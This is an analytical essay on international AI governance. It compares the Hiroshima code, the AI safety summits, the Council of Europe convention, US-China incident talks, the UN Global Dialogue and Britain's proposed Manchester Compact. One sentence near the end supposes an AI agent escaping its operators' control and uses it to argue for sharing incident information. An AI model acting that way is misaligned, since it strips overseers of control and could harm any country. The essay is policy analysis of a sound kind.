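The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process at their summit there in May 2023. On 30 October they published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code asks developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what the models can and can't do, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content.

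Checking what companies did took longer than writing the code. The OECD opened a reporting system in February 2025, and by that spring twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had filled in its questionnaire. This first evidence of follow-through came almost two years after the launch, and it was weak because the companies described their own practices and nobody verified the answers. In May 2024 Japan started a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that support the process, but these governments joined after the G7 had settled the text.

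Britain announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November. The United States and China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. About a dozen developers had published one by the end of 2025. These frameworks were probably the summits' most useful result for frontier AI, and companies didn't need a consensus of governments to produce them.

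Later summit declarations had more signatories and were less demanding. About sixty countries and organisations signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which contained only voluntary measures and focused on access to AI and its benefits. A group of states can therefore grow quickly if its members drop their most demanding subject.

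### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's ministers made AI a priority in July 2019. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes the treaty process that followed. A first committee studied whether Europe needed a treaty and consulted more than 200 participants. A second committee then received a mandate to write one, but European Commission officials deliberately slowed its work in 2022 because the EU had not finished its own AI legislation. The Commission obtained its negotiating instructions that November, and serious negotiations began in spring 2023. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

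The American negotiators, who took part as observers, also didn't want a treaty to commit the US before Congress had passed a general AI law. They pressed for broad principles covering only governments' use of AI. Many EU members accepted a looser text in the hope that more countries would join. They gave up little, because the AI Act would bind them anyway.

The compromise left out much of what matters for frontier AI. The convention exempts national security and lets each member choose how to deal with private companies. Ukraine, for example, declared it would take "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's duties to companies directly, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. China did not take part in the talks.

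Ratification has also been slow. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect three to four months after the fifth, according to a release published by Irish Tech News. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. At least 19 parties had signed by then, judging by a January count in the Center for Eurasian Studies' *Armenia Signs the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the end of June, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date for entry into force. Even if the remaining ratifications had arrived on 1 July, the convention could not have taken effect before November 2026, more than seven years after the ministers' decision.

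Hoxtell expects the treaty's value to depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. EU members can meet its requirements by following the AI Act, so the treaty would change little if only they ratified it.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, have moved faster by talking to each other. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks had begun by 24 September, when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was still rejecting AI guardrails in public. The next day, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

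*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also issued separate statements. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

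Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He also said he did not expect competition between the two countries to affect this understanding (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had said how it would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

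These understandings took months and involve the two governments whose consent matters most. But they don't limit what American or Chinese companies may build or publish, and outsiders have no text to judge either government's conduct against.

### Can small groups write binding rules quickly?

Smaller groups of states can act quickly if their members already agree on the aim. Twelve European governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights in November 1950, a little over a year after work on it began. It took effect in 1953 and created a court to enforce it. The governments had recently lived through a war against Nazi Germany, and they wanted protection against any return to dictatorship.

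The EU has gone furthest on frontier AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it took effect in August 2024. But EU members had spent decades building common institutions and had already agreed that a majority could outvote a minority. The G7 and the G20 have nothing comparable. A new group would need years to build such institutions, or would have to rely on each member's own laws.

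Outside the EU, small groups have therefore been fast mainly when they asked for voluntary action.

### The first Global Dialogue

The UN's forum for these questions, the Global Dialogue, met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's cyber forum, and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Governments, companies, researchers and others sent more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of preparation, according to the United Nations (2026). The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

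López had told reporters in April that the process should produce tangible outcomes, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported. The main outcome was a summary that the co-chairs wrote themselves, so no government had to approve it and none committed itself to anything. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

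- AI has great promise, provided that governments weigh it against the risks and countries build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Everyone involved must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

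"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes, but none of the areas of convergence specifically addresses frontier model safety. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for red lines at the opening, according to IISD, but participants did not agree on any. The meeting also set no common standards for testing models and created no system for reporting incidents.

These gaps matter less if the Dialogue's purpose is to bring governments into the discussion. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are closing. Attendance supports their view. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 belonged to none of the seven initiatives that its advisory body counted in 2024. Only 75 belonged to at least one, so at least 85 or so of the 163 countries that sent delegations to Geneva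 must have come from the group of 118.

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes 118 countries as absent from every influential AI process, but the UN body counted only seven initiatives, and it did so before the New Delhi summit. The number is probably lower now. There was still a real imbalance, since only the G7 members took part in all seven.

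### Three views of the UN's role

The United States rejects a governing role for the UN, though it has used the UN for other purposes. Under President Biden, it led the negotiations on the General Assembly's first AI resolution. The Trump administration called the Scientific Panel an overreach, and in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American position has some merit, because most UN members have no frontier developers and could vote for restrictions that would mainly burden other countries. Rivals could also support rules that slow American companies while their own catch up.

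China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, partly out of self-interest. It belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, while many developing countries in the General Assembly share its wish for wider access to AI. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. China also offers open-weight models, which Roytburg describes as a way of courting other governments.

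China doesn't rely on the UN alone. In 2025 it proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and it dealt directly with Washington on AI incidents. Like the United States, it seems to prefer talks among a few states on matters of its own security.

Developing countries mostly want computing power, training, data in their own languages and a say in rules that will affect them. They don't form a single bloc on AI. India has hosted an AI summit and, like Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, belongs to the G20, while a small country without a testing institute may depend on the UN for all its information about AI. Money is a common problem. The Fudan article lists the Scientific Panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and a foundation, the Omidyar Network. It also notes that rich countries still pay for many bodies meant to help poorer ones.

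### Small groups first, then the UN

A few willing governments could write a rule, and the UN could spread it later. This appeals to governments that want to act before everyone is ready. Japan has followed the first half of the plan by recruiting supporters for the Hiroshima code.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is an encouraging precedent. The G7 created it in July 1989, and its sixteen original members issued forty recommendations the following April. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. In 2005 the UN Security Council urged all states to follow them.

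The task force succeeded in part because it put pressure on countries outside the group. It assesses how well governments follow the standards and publishes lists of those that fall short, and banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries with suspicion. An AI group could try to apply similar pressure by making access to advanced chips or cloud computing depend on following safety rules. This would work on a country that needs to buy those things abroad, but much less well on the United States, which supplies many of them, or on China, which is building its own.

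AI principles have also spread from a small group to a larger one with little pressure. The OECD adopted its principles on 22 May 2019, and less than three weeks later G20 ministers, including China's and Russia's, endorsed principles drawn from them. The principles were voluntary and very general.

Small groups may also never widen enough to include every important state. The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missile technology. It grew to 35 members, but when China applied in 2004, the members did not admit it because they doubted its export controls. The concern was reasonable, but the regime still lacks a major missile producer.

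Excluded governments can also write a rival text. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention has about eighty members, many of them outside Europe. Russia objected to a provision on access to data in other countries, refused to join, and later proposed the UN treaty on the same subject. Governments now have two cybercrime conventions to apply. If the United States and its allies wrote AI rules without China, they would risk the same result.

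### UN principles with detail from smaller groups

Governments can also agree on a general principle at the UN first, then let smaller groups turn it into detailed rules. Guterres's call for red lines fits this approach, because a universal ban would still need definitions and tests. Hoxtell sees the UN's voluntary texts as a useful foundation for national and regional rules.

Human rights law is the best precedent. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. Less than two years later, the Council of Europe's members used it as the starting point for a binding convention. The UN did not adopt its own two human rights treaties until 1966, and they took effect in 1976. So a small group of states made the principles enforceable in its region more than two decades before the UN's treaties were in force.

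The plan goes wrong when groups interpret the same principle differently, which is likely to happen with "human control" of AI. Xi called for it in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement built around it. One government may take the phrase to mean that an officer approves each strike, and another that an engineer can switch off a model, yet both could claim to follow the UN principle.

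Duplication also creates extra work for governments and companies. Hoxtell cites an OECD collection of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, most of them non-binding. A ministry with two AI specialists can't hire people to compare them, as a large company can, and may end up copying whichever text its main trading partner prefers.

### Separate tracks that share information

Governments could also keep the tracks separate and exchange information between them, which is closest to what the Trump administration does now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) defend a modest version in which American and Chinese specialists compare safety practices for cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating an agreement. They recommend sending technical experts along with senior officials,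 partly because a US–China meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled.

The Cold War offers a good precedent for agreements among smaller groups of states. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from provoking one another at sea, with annual meetings to review incidents. They made both agreements without waiting for the wider disarmament talks that were continuing at the UN.

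The new AI channel between the United States and China could fail if one side declines to answer, and nothing published so far obliges either government to do so. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Separate tracks also let governments choose the forum that imposes the fewest obligations. The United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the Geneva conference in November. That same week, Trump agreed with Xi on keeping humans involved in military decisions. The two positions are compatible if the United States accepts the principle but objects to a treaty. Still, an unwritten understanding with one rival is much easier to reinterpret than a treaty with 128 members.

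Sharing information between tracks would reduce this problem. But the United States and China have announced no plan to tell other countries what they learn through their incident channel, even though an AI agent that escaped its operators' control could affect any of them.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's latest proposal would start with a group much larger than the G7. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham hoped to secure a global agreement in 2027, with Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public and stays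 out of the hands of bad actors.

The plan Burnham announced is mainly for a smaller group to act first, and the announcement gave the UN no part in it. The G20 is a better place than the G7 to widen an agreement. It consists of nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union. Counting the members of both unions, it represents about half of the UN's membership, including the United States, China, India and most of Africa. But countries represented only through the African Union have no seats of their own.

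The G20 also works by consensus, so Britain would still face a veto if it worked there instead of through the UN. Russia and the United States are both members, and the US president had rejected global AI rules eleven days before Burnham's announcement. The other members can go ahead without an objector, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. But an AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

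The schedule is not especially fast either. If leaders adopted the compact at the end of 2027, about fifteen months would have passed since Burnham first proposed it. In that time, AI time horizons would have grown about eighteenfold at METR's latest rate.

The technical part may be ready sooner, because the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The compact would therefore become outdated if it required particular methods. It could instead require developers to show independent testers that their current methods work, and let the institute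 update the tests.

Burnham's order of priorities risks delaying AI legislation in Britain. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the law will be delayed if the G20 talks drag on. Britain could avoid this by legislating now on matters that don't need international agreement, such as requiring British developers to report incidents.

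### Matching each task to a group

The size of the group should depend on which governments could make an agreement useless by refusing to join. For a limit on building or publishing the most dangerous models, those governments are the United States and China, so their dialogue is the natural place to begin, provided the subject is on its agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude policy on open models from the talks to keep them manageable, but that would leave out publication, the one step that nobody can reverse.

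Other countries could agree to such a limit later, and would need to if developers started moving to those countries to avoid it. The network of AI institutes can begin work on common test methods, provided it finds a way to work with China.

The UN is better suited to tasks that need many countries. A norm against attacking hospitals becomes stronger with each government that accepts it. Poorer countries need warnings and defensive tools wherever the attackers are based, and small groups of states have little incentive to help countries they left out. But a rule that most of the world accepts may not change what the most powerful states do, as happened with the nuclear ban treaty.

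The Global Dialogue could also make the smaller groups more accountable without governing them. Before the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, its co-chairs could invite the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe, the network of institutes, and the United States and China to submit a short yearly report. Each report would state what the group's members had promised, the evidence that they had done it, and which findings they could share with everyone else. Some groups would refuse, but the co-chairs would not need any government's consent to publish a list of those that answered.
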